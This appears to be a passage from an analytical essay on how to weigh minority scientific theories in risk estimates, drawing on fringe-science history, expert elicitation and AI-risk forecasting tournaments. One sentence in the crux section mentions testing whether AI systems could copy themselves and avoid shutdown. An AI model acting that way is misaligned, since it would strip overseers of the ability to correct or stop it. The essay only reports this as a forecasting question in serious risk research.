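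Physicists objected that this much fusion should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone in the room. The reported radiation also looked wrong. Water gives off gamma rays of about 2.2 million electronvolts when it stops neutrons from deuterium fusion. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, the original manuscript showed a peak at about 2.5 million, and the figure changed before publication, after someone pointed out the discrepancy to Fleischmann at a seminar. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the heat, and others withdrew reports that they had reproduced it. By late 1989, most scientists considered the claim dead, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

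Scientists took half a century to reach a verdict on continental drift but less than a year to reach one on cold fusion, so it was reasonable to ask whether they had judged cold fusion too quickly. Google spent about $10 million to investigate, according to *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research; Results Still Negative*. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019), by the team Google funded, reported no evidence of the effect. The team's tests included 420 samples of nickel powder, none of which produced excess heat, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019). The researchers still thought the behaviour of metals packed with hydrogen deserved more study.

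A negative result like this lowers a credence less than one might expect. Supporters have long said that the effect appears only under conditions that are hard to reproduce, so suppose the team had a 50% chance of seeing it if it is real. If it is not real, a negative result was practically certain. The Bayes factor is then about one half, and a credence of 1% falls to about 0.5%.

A small amount of research on cold fusion continues. In 2023 a US government agency gave $10 million to eight projects meant to "break the stalemate", according to *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (Nuclear News, 2023). Berlinguette's team has since found that packing deuterium into palladium raises the rate of fusion by 15% when a beam of deuterium ions strikes the metal. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, Ball thinks this vindicates the team's decision to look again,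 but stresses that the experiment is nothing like those of Fleischmann and Pons, whose 1989 claim still belongs among the failures.

### Four shorter cases

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and assumed bacteria could not live in the stomach. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren grew a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, from patients' stomachs. Critics replied that it might settle in damaged tissue rather than cause the damage. Marshall drank a culture of it in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. Stronger evidence came from clinical trials, in which ulcers returned far less often after antibiotics cleared the infection. An expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

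Also in 1982, the American neurologist Stanley Prusiner proposed that a protein alone, which he named a prion, causes scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. Every infectious agent then known carried DNA or RNA, so critics expected someone to find a hidden virus. Nobody did, and in 1993 researchers reported that mice without the gene for the protein did not catch the disease. Some scientists were still looking for a virus when Prusiner won a Nobel Prize in 1997. Later, researchers produced infectious prions from purified protein, which removed most of the remaining doubts.

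The French physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays in 1903. They supposedly came from hot wires, sunlit bricks and human bodies, and made a dimly lit surface look slightly brighter in a dark room. Other scientists published many papers that seemed to confirm the rays. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory, where Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to separate the rays. Wood secretly put the prism in his pocket, and Blondlot went on reporting the same measurements. The chemist Irving Langmuir told this story in a 1953 talk, later published as *Pathological Science* (1968).

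In the 1960s Soviet chemists led by Boris Deryagin reported that water condensed in very thin tubes became a denser liquid with a higher boiling point. In 1969 American researchers published a spectrum that seemed to show a new form of water, soon known as polywater. A letter in *Nature* that year warned that it might convert the world's ordinary water and called for extreme caution, so polywater was briefly a minority theory that, if true, carried a catastrophic risk. Chemists then found impurities in the samples, and Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs showed that the spectrum closely resembled that of sweat. Deryagin gave up the claim in 1973.

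### Why the famous cases mislead

Scientists accepted three of these six theories and rejected three, but 50% would be an absurd base rate because the cases were chosen for their fame. Survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group by the members that lasted, is severe in this field because textbooks cover the winners and most failures are forgotten. The physicist James Trefil observes that people who complain about closed-minded scientists usually bring up Galileo or Wegener. Suppose there were ten such heroes. The same list of ten would be compatible with a success rate of 10%, if 90 others made similar claims and were wrong, or 0.1%, if 9,990 others did.

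Scientists who doubted a fringe theory early on may have been reasonable even if it later proved true. Of the theories that deserve a 2% credence, about one in fifty should turn out to be true. A geologist who gave continental drift a 5% chance in 1926 may have judged the evidence well, though giving it no chance was a mistake.

Even a complete record would not yield a single rate, because the rate depends on the reference class, the group of past cases the analyst treats as similar. The counts below are invented, and each row is a subset of the one above it.

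| Reference class | Claims (invented) | Later accepted (invented) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heterodox claims, including unpublished ones | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% |
| Published in a refereed journal | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |
| Published, with a detailed mechanism | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Published, with a mechanism and independent replication | 30 | 6 | 20% |

The rate in the last row is 200 times the rate in the first. With a baseline estimate of 10% and a theory that puts the risk at 50%, the first row gives an overall estimate of 10.04% and the last gives 18%. For Penrose's theory, which puts the risk at 2%, the overall estimates are 9.99% and 8.4%.

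A narrower reference class resembles the theory more closely, but it contains fewer cases and leaves more room for argument about what belongs in it. If the class is limited to replicated findings, for example, N-rays would have qualified at their peak, when by Langmuir's account about half the papers supported Blondlot. Cold fusion also had positive replications for a few weeks.

Orch OR belongs at least in the third row, since its supporters have published a detailed mechanism. Whether it reaches the fourth depends on whether experiments like the one Wiest reported test the quantum part of the theory. Non-computable cognition rests mainly on a logical argument, which laboratories cannot replicate. Discontinuous takeoff is a forecast, so it is more naturally compared with past technologies than with past fringe theories.

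### Late recognition

Another difficulty is that some theories are still unresolved. A historian tallying successful and failed theories in 1950 would have counted continental drift as a failure. Citation studies offer some evidence on how long recognition takes. Some papers, called "sleeping beauties", go largely unnoticed for years and then suddenly become widely cited. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) summarizes an earlier finding that for papers with almost no citations, the chance of later recognition falls rapidly the longer they go unnoticed. For papers with occasional citations, the length of that period matters less.

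Analysts should therefore be wary of assuming that an old, neglected theory is due for a revival. But the finding is about how much attention scientists give to work, and Orch OR has had plenty since the 1990s. Critics of continental drift also knew Wegener's work well. Citations can also rise for reasons unrelated to truth. *A mathematical theory of citing* reproduced a sleeping beauty by simulating scientists who choose their references partly at random.

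"Sleeping beauties" are papers that go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited. The most extreme ones became important in disciplines other than those where they first appeared, according to *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015). A survey of experts in only one field may therefore miss the people best placed to see a theory's value.

### How often the majority is wrong

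One can also count accepted theories that failed, rather than rejected theories that succeeded. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that the history of science is full of theories that worked well in their day but that scientists now consider false. The ether, a substance that physicists thought carried light waves, is a standard example. Laudan suggested that such theories outnumber the successful ones we still accept by about six to one. Taken at face value, that ratio would justify serious doubt about any current consensus.

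Critics reply that the examples are not a fair sample. An essay published by Philsoc (2021), an Oxford philosophy society, notes that the source of the six-to-one ratio is unclear. It also cites the philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach's observation that every theory change on Laudan's list happened during the first 5% of all scientific work, because science has grown so much since then. Mizrahi argues in *Historical Inductions* that the cases in later versions of the argument were also picked unfairly.

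Another reply is that success can be good evidence of truth even if most successful theories are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 theories are true, and all of the true theories and 20% of the false ones succeed. Then 180 of the 280 successful theories, or 64%, are false. But success still raises the probability that a theory is true from 10% to 36%.

Even if Laudan is right, his argument gives little support to any particular minority theory. Oreskes explains that by the early twentieth century, three independent lines of evidence had refuted the idea that mountains form because the Earth is cooling and shrinking. Geologists who knew this still had several possible replacements, and continental drift was only one of them. Any probability we take away from the standard view has to be divided among all its rivals, including those nobody has thought of yet.

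Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, argues that some scientific claims are safe from this kind of doubt. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), Vickers proposes a test that doesn't require examining the evidence. A claim will last if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned.

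The obvious counterexample is the old belief that continents don't move. In a review of Vickers's book on the idea, Glenn Branch (2024) reports that Vickers found too little agreement and too little diversity in this case. Oreskes's history supports him, because continental drift was received more favourably in Europe than in America. Branch finds the diversity condition less convincing elsewhere. Vickers excludes nineteenth-century physics partly because about 99% of physicists were men, but he never defines a diversity of perspectives or shows that these men lacked it, which leaves the condition flexible enough to explain away almost any failure.

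Even if 300 independent claims had passed the test and none had failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule for zero failures. Until recently, nobody measured agreement on this scale. Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, tested a method in June 2023 by inviting 20,085 scientists to respond to a single statement. The network behind the survey has since grown from 30 to 80 institutions, though Linköping University (2025) reported that the network had no permanent funding.

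For minority theories, Vickers's test is most useful for checking how firmly experts have rejected them. If 95% of a large and varied field called it an established fact that a theory is false, a starting credence well below 1% would be easy to defend. Just over half of the researchers whom Francken and colleagues surveyed called quantum consciousness unpromising, which is a much smaller majority and a weaker judgment than calling it false. Falling short of 95% rejection is not evidence that a theory is true, but it does mean that Vickers's test doesn't justify ignoring it.

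### Signs before the verdict

An analyst can improve on a crude base rate if winners and losers looked different before scientists had settled the matter. In his 1953 talk, Langmuir listed six symptoms of what he called pathological science, in which honest researchers fool themselves:

1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause does not increase it.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection.
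3. Researchers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that contradict experience.
5. They answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
6. Support rises to around half of those involved and then fades away.

N-rays fit Langmuir's symptoms of pathological science well. Ten bricks supposedly produced no stronger an effect than one, and Blondlot claimed to locate a beam to within a tenth of a millimetre after it had passed through slits two millimetres wide. But several symptoms also fit theories that turned out to be right. Most American geologists considered continental drift a fantastic theory, and Wegener's estimate of how fast Greenland was moving was badly wrong. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pathological science* (2023) points out that quantum mechanics would have looked pathological to Newton. The sixth symptom, that support eventually fades away, doesn't help someone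 who needs an estimate today, because it can only be observed after scientists have rejected the theory.

Christopher Cooper made a broader objection in a letter to *Physics Today*, printed in *Second Opinions on Pathological Science* (1990). He wrote that critics could have called every controversial experiment he could think of pathological by stretching the list as Langmuir did. He thought only the first symptom had real diagnostic value by itself, and even that was grounds for suspicion, not rejection. In the same set of letters, the atmospheric scientist Robert Fleagle recalled that Langmuir himself, despite knowing the symptoms, had become convinced that seeding clouds in New Mexico once a week changed rainfall across much of the United States. Nearly all meteorologists were sceptical, and a panel of the American Meteorological Society found that he had not demonstrated the effect.

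The most informative sign is what happens to a claimed effect when researchers improve the measurement, especially when the observer does not know which result to expect. In 1929 Langmuir visited a Columbia University laboratory where a physicist named Barnes was counting flashes of light that supposedly depended on a precise voltage. Langmuir had an assistant change the voltage without telling Barnes, and the counts were no longer related to it.

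| Case | What better tests showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | The estimated speed fell sharply, but independent kinds of evidence agreed that continents move | Accepted |
| *Helicobacter pylori* | Clearing the infection kept ulcers from returning | Accepted |
| Prions | Mice without the protein's gene stayed healthy | Accepted |
| Cold fusion | Careful laboratories found no excess heat | Rejected |
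| N-rays | Blondlot's readings stayed the same without the prism | Rejected |
| Polywater | Analysis found impurities in the samples | Rejected |

Continental drift shows that an effect can be real even if estimates of its size shrink a great deal. The important evidence was the agreement among fossils, rock magnetism and the sea floor, which had few sources of error in common. The evidence for each rejected theory depended on one kind of measurement and failed when that measurement did.

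The pattern comes from six famous cases and a good deal of hindsight, so nobody can say exactly how far it should move a credence. If 90% of true theories and 20% of false ones pass a first round of better tests, a theory that starts at 2% rises to about 8% after passing and falls to about 0.3% after failing. On those assumptions, the test results matter as much as the choice between neighbouring rows in the table of reference classes.

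### Neural networks

Neural networks are an example from AI research of a minority programme that succeeded. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early version in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not perform some simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They also doubted that adding layers would help much. Most AI researchers turned to programs that followed explicit rules.

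A small group kept working on neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized an efficient way to train networks with several layers, and in the 1990s banks used neural networks to read handwritten cheques. Many researchers still preferred other methods, but opinion turned in 2012, when a network built by Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest. Its top five guesses left out the right label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Neural networks now underlie all the leading AI systems.

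The history of neural networks shows that AI experts can misjudge a method for decades, partly because a decisive test needs resources that do not yet exist. Researchers in 1969 had neither the data nor the computing power that made the 2012 ImageNet result possible. A theory's lack of success is weaker evidence against it when its supporters cannot yet run the test that would settle it.

The success of neural networks does not show that other minority views about AI deserve more credence. Neural networks are remembered because they succeeded. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand, also had determined supporters, but it never produced the general intelligence they hoped for. Neural networks were also a research programme rather than a single claim, so Minsky and Papert could be right about the networks they analysed while Hinton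 was right about much larger ones. The precedent is especially hard to use in support of Penrose, because a neural network is an ordinary computer program and its success came from more computation.

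## Asking experts how likely a theory is

The record of past fringe theories leaves an analyst with a wide range of possible starting credences. People who know the science should be able to narrow it. But it would be a mistake to poll them and treat the share who favour a theory as the probability that it is true, even if every expert were careful and honest.

Suppose a hundred experts correctly judge from the same evidence that a theory has a 30% chance of being true. If a pollster asks whether they believe the theory, none of them will say yes. If new evidence raises the chance to 60%, all of them will. The poll result goes from 0% to 100% while the probability only doubles. An analyst who wants a probability has to ask for one. A structured procedure for doing this is called elicitation.

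Experts' probabilities are hard to combine when the experts share their training, even if each probability is good. Suppose each of ten experts has a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and the analyst starts with even odds. If the ten reason independently and all reject a theory, the odds against it are almost 4,800 to 1. If all ten are repeating one textbook, they count as a single opinion, and the odds against the theory are only 7 to 3. Much of the scepticism about quantum states in microtubules goes back to Tegmark's calculation, so treating each sceptical neuroscientist as an independent check would overstate the evidence against them.

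Scientists also choose which theories to specialize in, so a theory can have much more support among its specialists than in the wider field. If 20 of the 1,000 scientists in a field find a theory plausible, and 10 of them specialize in it along with 5 of the other 980, then two thirds of the specialists support the theory, compared with 2% of the field. The specialists know the theory best, but they chose it partly because they already liked it, and most of the field has never examined it closely. A survey like the one by Francken and colleagues includes both groups.

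### Cooke's method

One remedy is to test experts on questions whose answers the analyst can check, and to give more weight to those who answer well. The risk analyst Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed this in the late 1980s, and *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains the procedure.

The analyst first writes calibration questions, usually about ten, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. For each of these questions, and for each question the analyst wants answered, an expert gives three numbers, from lowest to highest, that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. The lowest and highest numbers form a 90% range.

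If an expert judges uncertainty well, about one true answer in ten should fall outside the expert's range. If three out of ten fall outside, the expert may just have been unlucky, since even someone who judges uncertainty perfectly would have three or more misses 7% of the time. The chance of four or more misses is 1%, and the chance of five or more is 0.2%. A fuller version of this calculation gives each expert an accuracy score between 0 and 1.

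A second score measures how precise each expert's estimates are. An estimate that 5% to 10% of a population has been exposed to a hazard is more useful than an estimate of 3% to 90%. The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores, excludes experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff, and averages the remaining experts' estimates, weighted by their combined scores. Accuracy scores vary far more than precision scores, so an expert cannot make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

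Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 calibration questions. All nine had strong credentials, but their accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. An equal-weighted average scored 0.044, while a performance-weighted average, which used only two of the experts, scored 0.93. The two averages gave similar central estimates of the damage, but the equal-weighted average had ranges about a third wider.

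Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies with 516 experts, only 133 of whom passed a conventional statistical test of accuracy. They repeatedly weighted the experts by their performance on 80% of the calibration questions and tested those weights on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. Colson and Cooke report that weighting experts by citations instead can produce very inaccurate averages, and that experts' ratings of one another reflect experience and publications but not accuracy.

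This evidence comes almost entirely from the calibration questions, because answers to the questions of real interest rarely arrive in time. The method therefore depends on skill carrying over from one kind of question to the other. That is plausible for fish catches in the same lakes, but much less so for a question like "Does human thought go beyond computation?", where it is hard to say what the calibration questions would be. Colson and Cooke say that elicitation suits quantities that someone could measure in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans, but does not suit subjects without relevant measurements, such as the behaviour of a god.

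Analysts could test experts' judgment on only part of Orch OR. They could ask physicists and biologists how long a quantum state in a microtubule would last at body temperature, then score the answers against the results of forthcoming experiments. The scores would show who understands the physics of cells, but not who is right about whether the collapse of such a state is a moment of experience. Ten calibration questions are also too few to show whether an expert who says 2% should have said 0.2%.

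### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to find a knowledgeable minority without test questions. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, because the people who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right.

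The researchers also asked everyone to predict how other people would answer. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, probably because they knew a fact that most people don't. So "no" got more votes than people had predicted on average. The method selects whichever answer is more popular than predicted, which in this case is "no", the correct answer.

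To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know roughly how persuasive the wrong answer is but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so their average prediction of the share who will say yes is between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, lower than predicted, so the answer is no.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate the calculation with Reno, Nevada, which is west of Los Angeles although most people think it is east. Suppose 30% of people know this and expect 15% of others to agree, while the other 70% expect only 10% of people to say west. The average prediction is:

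0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%

Since 30% actually say west, that answer is surprisingly popular.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. One set of questions shows why it could matter for minority theories. Art professionals judged whether paintings were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 painting, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying yes, but a majority said yes only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that most art is cheap, and the vote in effect counted that fact once for every voter. Scientists likewise know that most fringe theories fail. If each of them marks a theory down for that reason, a poll counts the same base rate once for every scientist polled.

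The method has done less well at predicting events. When Rutchick and colleagues tried it on American football games, it was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. Among participants who had scored well on a football quiz, it did slightly better than the majority, 60.2% to 59.0%. For the 2018 US elections, it improved accuracy among people who had scored well on a political quiz but reduced it among people who only rated themselves extremely knowledgeable. So the method works best when someone can first identify the experts, which is much of the difficulty with a question that may never be resolved.

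Second, the method picks an answer instead of giving a probability. Suppose 14% of researchers think a theory is true, and their average prediction of that share was 8%. The method would select the theory outright, which doesn't help an analyst choose between a weight of 2% and one of 10%. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, also point out that the method's guarantee covers only questions with two possible answers, whereas there are many theories of consciousness. Their own method can handle more answers, but it requires most people's information to be roughly independent, which they warn is unlikely where everyone relies on the same few sources.

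A theory might also be surprisingly popular for reasons unrelated to knowledge. If researchers keep quiet about a view for fear of looking like crackpots, their colleagues will underestimate its support, and it will turn out to be surprisingly popular in an anonymous survey. A theory with a famous advocate such as Penrose could be less popular than predicted, because people may overestimate how many others believe it. Prelec and colleagues claim only that their method finds the best answer given the evidence available to the respondents, so it cannot make up for decisive evidence that nobody has yet.

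Experts who see one another's probabilities and revise their own can still miss what their combined evidence shows. Osipov and Osipov (2026) give an example in *Collective intelligence in science*. There are three equally likely possibilities, H, A and B, and H is true. One expert has ruled out A and another has ruled out B, so each reports a 50% probability for H, although together they know enough to be certain. When they see each other's figures, their next answers depend on how much they think their information overlaps. If each assumes the other has ruled out something different, both move to 100%. If they assume they have the same information, both stay at 50%. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they settle on about 69%. Sharing their findings would have made both certain at once, so Osipov and Osipov recommend a system that rewards experts for sharing their reasons.

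### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about human extinction, because forecasters learn slowly how accurate they were and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute then ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt to make forecasters exchange reasons about human extinction. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions.

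*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read a summary of another team's reasoning and could revise its forecasts again.

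The two groups ended far apart on AI. The median superforecaster put the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also note that the experts disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others.

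Some participants who commented on that announcement blamed the format. They had argued in slow written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and feedback could take more than a week. Other readers pointed to self-selection. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% therefore reflects the views of AI experts willing to spend months on a tournament about extinction, and experts in general may think differently.

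The wording of a question can affect the answers even more than the choice of respondents. In a related survey of the public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds than when asked for a percentage. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers, but the tournament did not test this. Anyone asking how likely a minority theory is should try both forms, because a person who thinks it is "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in 100,000 when asked for odds.

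### Scoring the forecasters

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and domain experts 8.6%.

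| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

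Superforecasters gave the four outcomes well under half the probability that experts did. They had treated rapid AI progress much as an analyst might treat a minority theory, and that progress happened. However, events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, and the same advances in language models probably drove all four results, so the forecasts count as fewer than four separate mistakes.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off on the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.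 Many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, so the success of the trend rule is only weak evidence against a sudden jump in AI.

The institute had hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust by seeing who did well in the short run. It found no significant relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about existential risk. This is a serious problem for any scheme like Cooke's, because performance on the best available calibration questions did not show which estimate of extinction risk to prefer. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

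The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute's report covering April and May 2026, shows that experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 since mid-2025, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. In the next survey, in May and June, the institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%, so superforecasters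 are no longer reliably the more sceptical group.

The question about artificial general intelligence asks what the panel will say. This makes the question possible to settle but changes its meaning. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP* and the accompanying report after critics noticed that it had presented one such forecast of other people's answers as a plain probability. The same confusion could easily arise with scientific theories. Forecasters can answer "Will most consciousness researchers accept Orch OR by 2050?", and an analyst can score their answers, but those answers are not probabilities that Orch OR is true. A geologist in 1926 could have correctly predicted that most colleagues would still reject continental drift in 1950, even though continents do move.

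### Looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023, after the tournament, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had referred the concerned group. Participants read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

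The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% at the start, and the sceptics' was 0.10%, which is the 250-fold gap that Lohn cites. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Even this small change was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

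The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. The participant's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average 25%, as they must if the person's beliefs are consistent. A good crux has possible estimates that are far apart and an answer that should bring the two sides closer together.

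One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weaker cruxes, though people often discuss them.

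The two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%. They disagreed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

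The two groups disagreed because they had different views of how to reason about the future. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group began with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others. For both groups, one of the more informative cruxes was whether people they respected would change their minds. That may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but it also means the participants' estimates were far from independent.

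The project suggests that discussion among experts is more likely to reveal why they disagree about a minority theory than to produce an agreed weight for it. If two experts put the probability of discontinuous takeoff at 1% and 30% because one distrusts multi-step arguments, averaging the two figures hides the reason for their disagreement, which is the only thing an analyst could usefully investigate.

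### The case against using such probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these numbers. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that there are only three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar enough to extinction from AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. That leaves the third, personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

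Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record cannot justify trusting that judgement when the events are rare. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. If the two predict different sets of events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better, using a common scoring rule. If both predicted the same events and all of these were very unlikely, about a thousand forecasts would probably be enough, which is still far more than the 38 questions in the tournament's first scoring.

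Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens, which encourages an unsure forecaster to err upwards. Combining many forecasts does not remove a bias that the forecasters share.

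One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the case for restriction to a higher standard because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. But that is a principle about government, and someone who thinks the burden should fall on those who create a danger will not accept it.

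They also wrote that anyone who trusts these estimates should trust the superforecasters', because domain experts have done worse in past research. In the 2025 scoring of the questions that have resolved, the two groups did equally well overall, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. This does not refute the charge that risk estimates are inflated, because underestimating what AI can do is different from underestimating the harm it will cause, but it does show that people who forecast AI do not always exaggerate.

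Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is especially strong against a weight on a minority theory, because such a theory usually has no close precedents and no forecaster with a relevant record. But leaving the theory out gives it a weight of zero, which is harder to justify than most small numbers. Their most useful advice here is that forecasters should explain how they reached a figure and what evidence they considered, so that policymakers can judge whether the figure is good enough for the decision. They also recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates.

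### When to defer

An analyst who disagrees with the experts surveyed has to decide whose judgement to use. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written on forecasting and catastrophic risk, argues for deference in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). He reasons that if two equally able and well-informed people disagree, an outsider would have no reason to favour either, and neither person should favour an opinion just because it is their own. Experts usually know more than the analyst, so their view should normally count for much more. Lewis distinguishes the credence that seems right to a person on their own reading of the arguments from the credence they should hold after taking everyone else's view into account.

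Suppose an analyst finds Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem fairly convincing and gives it a credence of 40%, but most specialists who have studied the argument reject it. On Lewis's view, the analyst's risk estimate should use a credence close to the specialists', perhaps 2%. The 40% is still worth mentioning to colleagues, along with the reasons for it, because it is the analyst's own judgment. If everyone in a survey reports only the credence they reached by deferring to specialists, an analyst who uses the survey will count the same few opinions many times.

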